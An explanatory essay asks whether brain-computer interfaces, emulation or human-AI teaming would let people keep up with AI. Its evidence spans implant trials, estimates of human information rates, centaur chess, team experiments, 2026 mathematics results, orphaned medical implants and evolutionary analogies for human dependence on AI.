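According to McGill's personal newsletter, *2026 Annual Report*, six people with severe paralysis of both arms received the device in Synchron's early trial, and none died or became permanently more disabled because of it. Six people are too few to reveal a rare complication. Synchron had planned a pivotal trial for 2026, but Neuralink describes LINK as the first US pivotal trial of an implanted interface, so Neuralink seems to have overtaken Synchron.

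Biederman's company, Bridge Neurotech, wants to read the brain without surgery. Biederman developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants, and is now building a wearable device that uses ultrasound. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is also working on an ultrasound interface. Functional ultrasound tracks blood flow, which increases where neurons are more active. Blood flow changes a second or so after the neurons' activity does, which is a serious handicap for reading anything as fast as speech, and the skull distorts the signal. By October 2026, Bridge had raised $13.5 million and was enrolling volunteers for its first human study, in which they do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. The study is open to healthy adults and to people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain implants. It tests whether the device works and is not expected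 to make participants more intelligent.

### Writing to the brain

Devices that send signals into the brain are much more common than devices that read from it. BCI Intel counts more than 200,000 people with stimulators, most of them for deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses to a small region to calm symptoms such as tremor. These pulses change how a circuit behaves but carry no information. Technology for putting detailed information into a brain is much less developed than the decoders that get words out of one.

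Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to join a brain to a machine. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, describes a visual implant that produces a hundred tiny flashes of light. He agrees that for now a spoken description would probably give a blind person more practical help. In 2024 the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister wrote that everyone who had received an implant in the eye was still legally blind, but in a 2025 trial of a newer chip, PRIMA, most participants with a common form of age-related blindness could read letters again.

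Uploading a skill would be harder still. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that copying a pianist's ability into somebody else would require a pattern of brain activity that fits the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting errors, all of which differ from the pianist's. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He leaves open whether an interface could one day write purely factual knowledge, which faces no such obvious obstacle, though no working method exists.

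Nobody has shown that a brain-computer interface makes a healthy person think better. The implant trials were not designed to test this, and Contrary Research says Neuralink plans to explore enhancement once it has shown that the technology is safe. A healthy person who used the UC Davis implant instead of speaking would communicate more slowly. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of earlier trials, puts the fastest speech implants at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in conversation.

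People may well still want enhancement. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* describes a retired surgeon who mainly hoped to talk easily with his family again, but cheerfully said yes when asked whether he would accept superhuman abilities as well. The same paper criticises what it calls the "bandwidth paradigm", the belief that more electrodes and faster data will keep expanding what interfaces can do.

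### Ten bits a second

Musk founded Neuralink on a version of that belief. He wants people to live in symbiosis with AI, and thinks the obstacle is the slow connection between them: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the person moving the fingers is about as slow as the fingers are, so the fingers are not the problem.

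They measure speed in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, which is two words or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, since a reader who sees the start of a word can often guess the rest. The typist's rate is therefore

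2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

A page of 3,000 characters contains about 3,000 bits by this measure. Sending it at 10 bits a second takes five minutes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could send it in 30 millionths of a second. The table shows how long other ways of getting the page out of a person's head would take, ignoring mistakes.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second | Time for the page |
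|---|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse (UC Davis patient) | 6.3 | 0.5 | 95 minutes |
| Speech implant (same patient, at home) | 56 | 4.7 | 11 minutes |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 | just under 4 minutes |

The implant made an enormous difference to a man whose muscles had failed him. Based on the table, someone who can type or talk would gain much less, unless the brain could produce words a lot faster than the mouth can say them.

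Zheng and Meister looked for evidence of that in tasks where the body hardly matters. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it from memory without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes in 65 bits. One record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, before making any moves. People memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second and binary digits at about 5. Professional players of the video game *StarCraft*, whose fingers look extremely fast, had a rate of 10 bits a second.

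The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. The cells that detect colour in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million for each bit that affects what the person does. Zheng and Meister call this ratio possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. People follow one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider one move at a time, though handling a hundred at once would be useful.

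"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, slow enough that he could use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that there seems to be a speed limit on conscious thought, and that neural engineering may be unable to get round it.

### Objections to the estimate

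Ten bits a second is a round number for results that vary a good deal. Zheng and Meister's list includes reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, recognising objects at 30 to 50 and, from a study of 17 languages, speech at 39. Angle also uses about 40 for speech. Estimates for speech differ partly because researchers disagree about how much of a sentence a listener could have predicted, and a method that allows for less prediction counts more bits. Zheng and Meister reply that a factor of a few hardly matters when the gap they want to explain is a factor of a hundred million. That is fair for their question, but a fourfold speed-up would matter to someone writing a page. Even so, every rate on the list is far below the speed of a computer network.

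The estimate also leaves out what the body does unconsciously. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the signals that keep people standing or help them recover from a trip. Angle calculates that fourteen groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, measured ten times a second, would need about 465 bits a second. But this overstates the rate because it treats every position as equally likely, when an elbow that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. Sauerbrei finds the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for working with an AI.

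Jiang raises a more difficult doubt. Every measurement comes from people acting through an ordinary body, so a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain and never get out. Zheng and Meister regard this as an illusion. They argue that people could do any of a thousand things in the next second and mistake this for doing them all at once. The speedcubing result supports them, though it tests how fast people take in information and is weaker evidence about how fast they can have ideas. Jiang treats the question as open.

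If a faster stream does exist, reading it may not help much. A better implant would pick up words the user was reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back, along with the ones she meant to say. Either she would have to select the words for her message, and be limited again by how quickly she can choose, or the software would select them, and the output could be very fast but would be partly the software's. Jiang still expects real gains from better implants at first, through fewer errors and less effort, and smaller ones as the user's own choices become the slowest step.

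A 10-bit device may still not be enough. Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of the whole car to read a number plate that takes only a few bytes to send. Angle, who has an interest in selling implants, also points out that people care about more than completing tasks. For example, someone who could only tell a robot to play golf for him would exchange very few bits but miss most of the enjoyment of playing.

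### Copying a brain

Copying a brain to make an emulation would avoid the bottleneck, because the makers would record the brain's structure directly instead of asking its owner to describe it. Zheng and Meister's figures give a rough idea of the file's size. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and describing the strength of each takes about 5 bits, or some 50 terabytes in total. The file would also have to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a plain list would be nearer 500 terabytes, which is still small enough that storage is not what is holding emulation back.

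Researchers map a brain by preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. In 1986 they published the first nearly complete map of a nervous system, that of a roundworm with 302 neurons. A map of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

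Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped this way. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of its brain, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded tens of thousands of the neurons while the living mouse watched videos, so they could compare the wiring with the neurons' activity. A team from Harvard and Google had published a map of a similar-sized piece of human cortex the year before, using images that took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole human brain, about 1.2 million times larger, would need about 1.7 billion terabytes of images to produce the 500-terabyte list.

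Software did most of the tracing of the adult fly's brain, but people still spent about 33 person-years correcting it. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's, so correcting its tracing at the same rate would take about 20 million person-years. Only much better automatic tracing could make that practical.

An emulation needs both a particular brain's wiring and neurons that behave as that brain's neurons do. Researchers have made progress on each separately but have not yet combined them. In 2024 researchers built a simple working model of the adult fly's brain from a map of a real fly's wiring. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would drive the fly's feeding movement, and experiments on real flies mostly confirmed the predictions. However, the model treated its neurons as nearly identical units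 and could not learn. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Those neurons were far more realistic, but the team assembled the wiring from general data about mice, not from a map of one mouse's brain.

Work on the roundworm suggests that the second part will be difficult. Researchers had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades, but by 2025 they still could not simulate the full range of a living worm's behavior. A wiring diagram shows where the connections are, but gives only indirect evidence of how strong they are, how they change with experience, and how hormones and other chemicals alter them. For a human emulation, researchers would have to find out which of these details matter to a person's thinking and then measure them in one individual. They would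 also need to check that the copy thinks as the original did, which would be harder because present methods require slicing the brain and so leave no living original for comparison.

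## Would a merged human keep up with AI working alone?

People who argue for merging often say that it would let humanity keep up with AI. That is true only if a person joined to an AI can achieve something the same AI couldn't achieve as well alone. Doing better than unaided people isn't enough, because almost anyone with a good enough AI can do that.

### The case for growing together

In his 2017 essay, Altman argues for a merge as a way to avoid conflict with AI. He treats superhuman AI as certain to arrive unless people destroy themselves first, and he expects two species that both want to dominate the planet to fight over it. A merge would put humans and AI on one team, so he calls it "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he offers is that humanity serves as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.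 He doesn't explain what the human members of the team would contribute. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published by his company OpenAI, gives a more modest reason for the investment, which is that brain-computer interfaces would give people a more direct way to express what they want.

Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay, imagines a larger role for humans, with everyone commanding the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred-person one, then a thousand-person one. Technical skill would no longer limit people, and the quality of their goals would matter more, as would old advantages such as charm and connections. Ball thinks augmenting the brain, perhaps with just a wearable device, is probably the only way to keep up with everything these companies would produce. He also suggests that AI may lack the tacit knowledge that people use all the time but can't write down,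 and that a closer connection to the brain could supply it. But he admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace.

The newest version comes from Vie McCoy, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI to work full-time on "Coevolution" and announced the move on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reproduces the start of the announcement, and *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes a longer statement. McCoy expects that, by default, people will end up "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)" rather than extinct, and sums this up as p(zoo), a play on p(doom), the field's shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. Bernal also forecast a human zoo, though he thought altered humans would run it.

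McCoy proposes slowing the development of the most advanced models and using neurotechnology to make people smarter. People could then make a better-informed decision about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. McCoy doubts that the human mind has reached its limit and thinks today's AI could help improve it.

This plan depends on holding AI back until people catch up, which could take a long time because enhancing healthy people is still only a hope. McCoy already considers the industry's voluntary slowdowns inadequate. Huffman, a software engineer, would quite like a mathematics coprocessor in his head but refuses an internet connection. He can't see how anyone would enforce the guardrails that the middle path needs.

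Another researcher, Bashkansky, left OpenAI in July to join Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain recordings made without surgery into text. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that AI will stop being a coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with" and become an extension of its user. In her scenario for 2027, she puts on a headband and reviews work that her AI agent has been doing for more than a day. The labels on a chart confuse her, and within seconds the software turns her confusion into a request to relabel it. Later, while making coffee, she thinks briefly about the next day's lunch guest, and the agent updates a chart she might want to show him. She keeps up more easily in this scenario mainly because the agent no longer waits for her to finish a thought.

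Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers on which uploaded minds ran, and who could join. Torres predicts that technology billionaires, who already have gated communities and bunkers, will never let the masses in. Torres also argues that uploaded people would be a new species, because they would have no bodies, would not age, and could pass memories to one another until the boundaries between individuals dissolved. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and describes what Altman considers a good outcome as the extinction of humanity.

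The question about ownership is serious for anyone whose mind might run on rented hardware. The prediction about the masses is too sweeping if it covers the lighter forms of merging, since many people who aren't billionaires already use chatbots. The argument about species applies to uploads, but only weakly to someone wearing a headband. Torres is mostly asking whether a merge would be fair and whether the result would still be human, but a merged person could keep up with AI even if the answer to both questions is no.

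### What happened in chess

Any kind of work can go through three stages. In the human period, people do better than machines, which help a little or not at all. In the cyborg period, human-AI teams do better than either people or AI alone. In the AI period, people add nothing to what AI does alone or make the result worse.

One way to tell the stages apart is to ask how best to spend $1,000 on a job. In the human period, all of it should go to human labour. In the cyborg period, the best plan splits it between human labour and computing, and would still do so if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving one dollar from computing to human labour makes the result worse. Different kinds of work reach these stages at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

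Chess has been through all three. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, reports that human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The 2005 winners were two American amateurs running three computers, and they beat grandmasters who also had strong computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credited their win to their method of working with the machines.

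In human-computer chess teams, people usually chose which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than adding their own chess judgement, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). As engines improved, this stopped being worth doing. Choosing between engines became useful again when engines built on different principles appeared, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero, but by then a program was making the choice.

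avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passes on a bleak generalisation by the writer Gwern, that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. Ten years roughly fits chess, counting from Kasparov's match to the last of the tournaments that Shoresh describes, though the teams were still winning at that point and the real end is hard to date. A commenter objected that games with a limited set of moves and no hidden information are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have written books telling people to generalise from them. This is a fair complaint about the books, but it doesn't answer the objection. A chess program can play itself millions of times and find out at once who won, and nobody can practise running a ministry that way.

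Correspondence chess may be an exception, because players have days for each move and may use engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that the engine does not do all the work and that people and engines research the openings together. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player describes games won with new opening moves prepared long before play began, including one inspired by a human idea. His opponents could also use engines, so his wins are evidence that one human-engine team can beat another, not that a team can beat an engine playing alone.

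Adding a person can make a team worse, even though the team could always ignore her, because it is hard to know when to ignore her. Suppose a grandmaster and a chess engine disagree in 100,000 positions, and the grandmaster is right in 100 of them. Suppose also that she is very good at judging when to trust herself. She overrules the engine in 90 of the 100 positions where she is right, and in only 1 per cent of the others, which is 999 positions. In total, she overrules it 1,089 times and is right 90 times, or about 8 per cent. Unless her good moves gain far more than her bad ones lose, the team would do better by always playing the engine's move.

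Shoresh tested whether a weaker partner could still help a stronger one by pairing Leela, a chess engine that taught itself by playing, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. The pair had considerable potential to play better than either program alone, provided something chose well between their moves. A network that Shoresh trained to make that choice, with no chess expertise built in, chose better than an expert did. So humanlike moves may still help a very strong engine, but a machine was better than the expert at recognizing when to use them.

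### Experiments with people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of experiments outside chess, though it is now dated. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

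Working together usually helped when the people were better than the AI at a task, and usually hurt when the AI was better. The overall average doesn't show this pattern, which should outlast the systems in those experiments. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to accept advice. If that is right, teams will lose their advantage on more and more tasks as AI improves. Teams did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks.

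A later trial found a much larger loss. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the chatbots were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important symptoms and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. The connection between person and machine was part of the problem, which gives some support to those who want a better connection. However, faster transmission would not have helped users who didn't know which symptoms mattered.

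Workplace experiments have given more encouraging results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two people without it. But they did not test AI alone, so we can't tell from their result whether the professional was still needed. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of recent chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where AI improves a person's performance, from synergy, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. It recommends testing people, AI and teams on the same task and reporting who made the final decision.

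Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and the Procter & Gamble experiment took place that year. Both studies are better evidence of how people handle advice than of what a person can add to the much stronger systems of late 2026.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

More recent evidence comes from mathematics, though not from controlled experiments. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth outside force can make them "blow up", producing infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

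A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) explains that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them, with almost no human help after the prompt. Nobody had to discuss ideas with it or help it out of dead ends, which is most of what a human collaborator does.

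On the other side are the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, another AI company. On 20 November they released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result because they could not choose a force to cause the blowup. They and Matei Coiculescu also proved blowup for the related Euler equations. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have versions that a computer can check, as Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

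So the agents were first by ten weeks, and the people working with AI went further. These results don't show that the two methods are equally good, because it's unclear how much people contributed to either proof. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, two people supplied the idea that the 10,000 agents developed, and the September proof is partly an achievement of a human-AI team. How much the people added to the November proof depends on what the same AI would have done on the same problem without guidance, which can't be determined from the proof alone.

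The safest conclusion is that in late 2026 mathematics was in a cyborg period for at least some of its hardest problems. For many other problems that period had already ended, and one sentence from a person was enough for AI to solve them.

### A slow brain amid fast machinery

A person who adds something valuable can still delay the rest of the work. An OpenAI employee described this in June 2026 as a slow brain amid fast machinery. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic in 1967, when he asked how much extra processors would speed up a computer if part of a program had to run one step at a time.

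Let h be the share of a project's original working time that has to remain with a person, and suppose that AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

A project that used to take 100 days might need a person for 5 of them. If AI does the other 95 days' work a hundred times faster, that work takes just under a day and the whole project takes about 6 days, which is about 17 times faster. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 5 days, so it can never go more than 20 times faster, and the machines are idle for nearly all of that time.

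Merging might help by making the person faster. If she does her share k times as fast, the ceiling rises from 1/h to k/h. The table compares a person at ordinary speed, a person whose interface makes her four times faster, and an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster. The fourfold figure is generous, since no implant has come near that speedup. It is roughly the ratio of the higher estimates for speech to the ten bits a second at which Zheng and Meister think people act.

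| Share of the work that needs a person | Ceiling at ordinary speed | Person 4 times faster | Person 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |

A fourfold improvement is worth having, but a firm can get the same ceiling without surgery by cutting the person's share from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent, and this gets easier each time the AI improves. A rival that cuts the share to zero has no such ceiling, though it still has to wait for experiments to finish and factories to open, as firms with people in them do.

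The October manuscripts illustrate how quickly the human share of the work can become the slow part. At ten minutes per prompt, one person could have written all 4,000 in about four months of office hours, but reading the 722 results at one a day would take about three working years. Mathematicians are reducing this delay by handing the checking to computers as well. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer could verify, according to the Xena Project's November report. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, but that is a much smaller job than reading the proof. Most other work has no proof checker, so a person who wants to be sure of a result still has to check it themselves.

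Amdahl's formula is stricter than reality in assuming a single queue. A company with a thousand separate projects can hire a thousand people to supervise them. This works for reading unrelated manuscripts, but it works badly when each decision depends on the one before, or when one person has to make all the decisions, such as a head of government or an owner who doesn't trust her deputies.

### Supplying goals instead of speed

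One reply is that people don't need to be fast, because they decide what the work is for. A shareholder who gives one instruction a year takes up almost none of a company's time, so h is tiny and the ceiling is very high. Ball's picture of everyone as a chief executive relies on this. Similarly, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* argues that a person whose moves make a chess team worse may still be valuable for setting objectives, choosing tools or handling exceptions. On this reading, the people in centaur chess moved from playing alongside the machine to directing it.

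Chess gives some reason for doubt, because choosing between engines was a form of directing, and a program took that over too. The same could happen to any decision that has a right answer. A machine can learn to judge which engine will play better from a given position, or which research project is most likely to succeed, by seeing what happens. Questions about what a particular person wants are at least partly different, because the answer depends on her. An AI might predict, perhaps better than her husband could, that she would rather fund a hospital than an opera house. But it is her preference that makes the prediction correct, so she remains relevant as long as somebody cares what she wants.

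Authority has a similar basis. A law can require a minister's signature on every large contract, and however much AI improves, she will still have to sign until somebody changes the law. But if AI prepares 500 contracts a day and she works eight hours, she has less than a minute for each. Either the contracts wait for her and rival governments move faster, or she signs without reading them. If she does that, she would keep her legal authority, but the AI would make most of the decisions.

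This reply explains how a person could stay involved, but it does little to support merging, since an unmerged owner can give one instruction a year just as easily as a merged one. An interface would help if it conveyed her goals more accurately, including those she could never put into words, which is what Ball hopes for and Bashkansky describes. But software that has learned her tacit knowledge and tastes has less need to ask her again.

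### A brain without the speed limit

The other reply is to speed up the person. An emulated brain would not be limited to the speed of living neurons, and could in principle run as fast as its owner could pay for. Human emulation is still a long way off, but the economist Robin Hanson forecast in detail what would follow from it in *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his word for an emulated person.

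Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human, so a year of its life would take less than nine hours. An em mathematician could have lived ten years during the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Managers would run faster than the people they managed, so they could supervise a large staff without slowing it down. The economy would double every month or so. All of this might last only a year or two of ordinary time before something else replaced it.

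Speed would remove the bottleneck, but it would not make the em better at the work. An emulated chess grandmaster would have the equivalent of fifty hours for a move that normally takes three minutes. Correspondence players have long had that much time, and hardly anyone thinks an unaided one could hold out against a modern engine. An em might do much better at tasks where people are limited mostly by time, such as reading, and copies of it could share the work. But if the machines are also better at the task, the em is in the same position as the person supervising the hotel reviews, even though it works faster.

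Hanson's forecast also depends on his assumption that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human jobs, so that they would compete mainly with one another and with slow biological humans. In 2026, the other kinds of AI are well ahead. A firm with $1,000 to spend on a proof would run an emulated mathematician only if she produced more for the money than AI agents did, and her emulation would have to use computing power for everything else a human brain does, such as controlling a body, which the proof doesn't require.

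Even in Hanson's world, keeping up would not make most ems rich. Anyone could copy a good worker as often as they liked, so competition would push wages down to little more than the cost of running the hardware. Employers would copy only the most productive people, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand original humans. A billionaire whose wealth came from what he owned rather than from his work would probably not be among them. He could still pay for a copy of himself, but it would have to live on his investments, as Hanson expects biological humans to do.

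## Would merging end dependence on machines or deepen it?

An implant can free its user from relying on other people but make her rely on the company that supplies it. Some people with medical implants discovered this when their supplier ran out of money. Their devices fall far short of the merging that Altman and Bashkansky hope for, but their experience is the best evidence so far of what it is like to have a company's product as a working part of the body.

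### When the supplier stops

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold an implant called the Argus II to people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that destroys the retina. A camera in the user's glasses filmed the scene, and a processor on their belt turned the pictures into commands for electrodes in the eye. Users saw flashes of light and rough shapes. About 350 people received the implant.

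In 2019 the company told users that it was dropping the Argus II to work on a brain implant, but promised to keep supporting the device "for years to come". Eight months later it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling users, as Strickland and Harris (2022) recount in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete*. One user needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, and nobody at the company would tell him whether the scan was safe with the implant in his eye.

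The users had the implants in their heads but controlled little else. Second Sight's *Argus II User manual* warned them not to use anyone else's equipment with the system. After Strickland and Harris began asking questions, the company offered glasses and processors from a limited stock, but no repairs or replacements for the implants. *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) reports that limited support resumed after a merger in 2023. It calls the users' position a hold-up problem, because the patient is locked into the technology while the manufacturer can leave whenever it stops being profitable.

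This mattered more to users whose devices had worked well. One man had already given up on his after disappointing results, so he lost little. Another had liked his so much that he got a second implant in his other eye.

Patients can also lose access to the software their implants need. When Autonomic Technologies collapsed in 2019, more than 700 people had its implants for cluster headaches. Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues report in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* that patients and doctors could no longer open the proprietary software they needed to recalibrate the devices. The outcome was a little better when Nuvectra, which made stimulators for chronic pain, failed, because the firm that bought its intellectual property later offered the technical information to any company seeking approval for a similar device.

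Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost a device that was still working. In 2010 she joined a trial of an implant from the company NeuroVista, which read her brain activity and warned her of seizures in time for her to take a drug. She had about three seizures a month before the trial and none during its two years. She had barely left the house before, but with the implant she could drive and see people. Then NeuroVista went bankrupt. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. Surgeons removed it anyway, and the seizures came back.

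Buying the implant might not have helped Leggett for long, because its battery lasted only three years. She also needed someone to make and fit a new battery and keep the software working. A billionaire in her position could have bought the whole company and kept its engineers on. That billionaire would then have been both merged and in control, but the control would have come from owning the company rather than from having the implant.

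Giving up an implant can also get harder with time. Kouvas and colleagues note that Neuralink's leadership has said removing its electrodes is feasible in the first three months, before scar tissue forms. After that, the threads become embedded in the brain.

### How a partner loses its independence

A much older form of this problem occurs in bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells. A free-living bacterium has to make most of what it needs. But if a host supplies an amino acid, a mutation that breaks the bacterium's gene for making it does no harm, so natural selection doesn't remove the mutation. Over many generations the broken gene disappears. The bacterium rarely meets others from which it could pick up a working copy, so it can't go back to living alone. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has about 600 genes, while its free-living relative *E. coli* has more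 than 4,000.

Mitochondria, which supply most of a human cell's energy, also descend from free-living bacteria. A human mitochondrion uses more than a thousand kinds of protein but has kept the genes for only 13. The genes for the rest are in the cell's nucleus, so the mitochondrion depends on the cell to make those proteins and send them in, much as an Argus II user depends on others for spare parts.

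The same thing happened more recently in a marine alga. Tau Zero's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes the nitroplast, a former bacterium that captures nitrogen for the alga, divides when the alga does and imports proteins that the alga's genes encode. The association between the two is about ninety million years old.

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *PNAS* that humans and AI might combine in a similar way into a single evolutionary individual, meaning a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, as it acts on a human body rather than on each cell separately. They open their article, in a passage reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), by imagining an AI spread throughout society that advises people, learns from them and shapes them in turn. Nobody would have to plan the combination,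 because competition could favour the groups that relied on AI most effectively. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises one possible result, in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information hub.

Selection could act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs differed from one another, some left more descendants than others, and the descendants inherited what made their parents' pairing successful. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the last condition could be met simply by copying the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to a device for each child. If families did this for long enough, selection could favour people who did well with their AI even if they did worse without it.

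Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, concedes that a single AI that never reproduces would not meet the full standard. Such an AI would change which people had more children, but the human-AI combination would have no offspring of its own. He also describes a route to reproduction through business. A firm that encoded its routines and knowledge in an AI could copy the AI to a new site and recruit people to work around it, and the new firm would resemble its parent. Competition could then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would keep the employees who complied with the AI. This version seems the most plausible for the coming decades, because a firm can open a branch in months while a human generation takes more than twenty years.

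The comparison with cells fails in several ways. Mitochondria pass to the next generation inside the egg, but people don't inherit AI biologically. Children of heavy AI users are still born with a complete human genome, and someone who has lost a skill through using AI can often relearn it, whereas *Buchnera* can't regain the genes it has lost. Companies also replace their models far too quickly for humans to evolve adaptations to any one of them, and a government can change how people use AI by passing a law.

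Second Sight's users also lacked a protection that mitochondria have. A cell that starves its mitochondria dies too, but the company's managers could stop supporting the implants and carry on with their lives. This makes an implant user's dependence shallower than a mitochondrion's but also less secure.

### Who would be in charge?

Rainey points out that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the partner that started a union will control it. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, even though they invented AI. Hochberg is less worried and notes that many of life's major transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

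Neither view settles who would be in charge within a merged mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats that as a separate problem, because a human-AI pair could evolve as a unit without thinking as a single mind.

The person's own impression is not a reliable guide. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One woman stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and began saying "I moved my arm". Another user got angry at themselves, not the machine, when it carried out a wrong command. People evidently come to feel responsible for a device that works smoothly, including for its mistakes. Another user said they had to suppress all emotion to make the interface work, so the user did some of the adapting.

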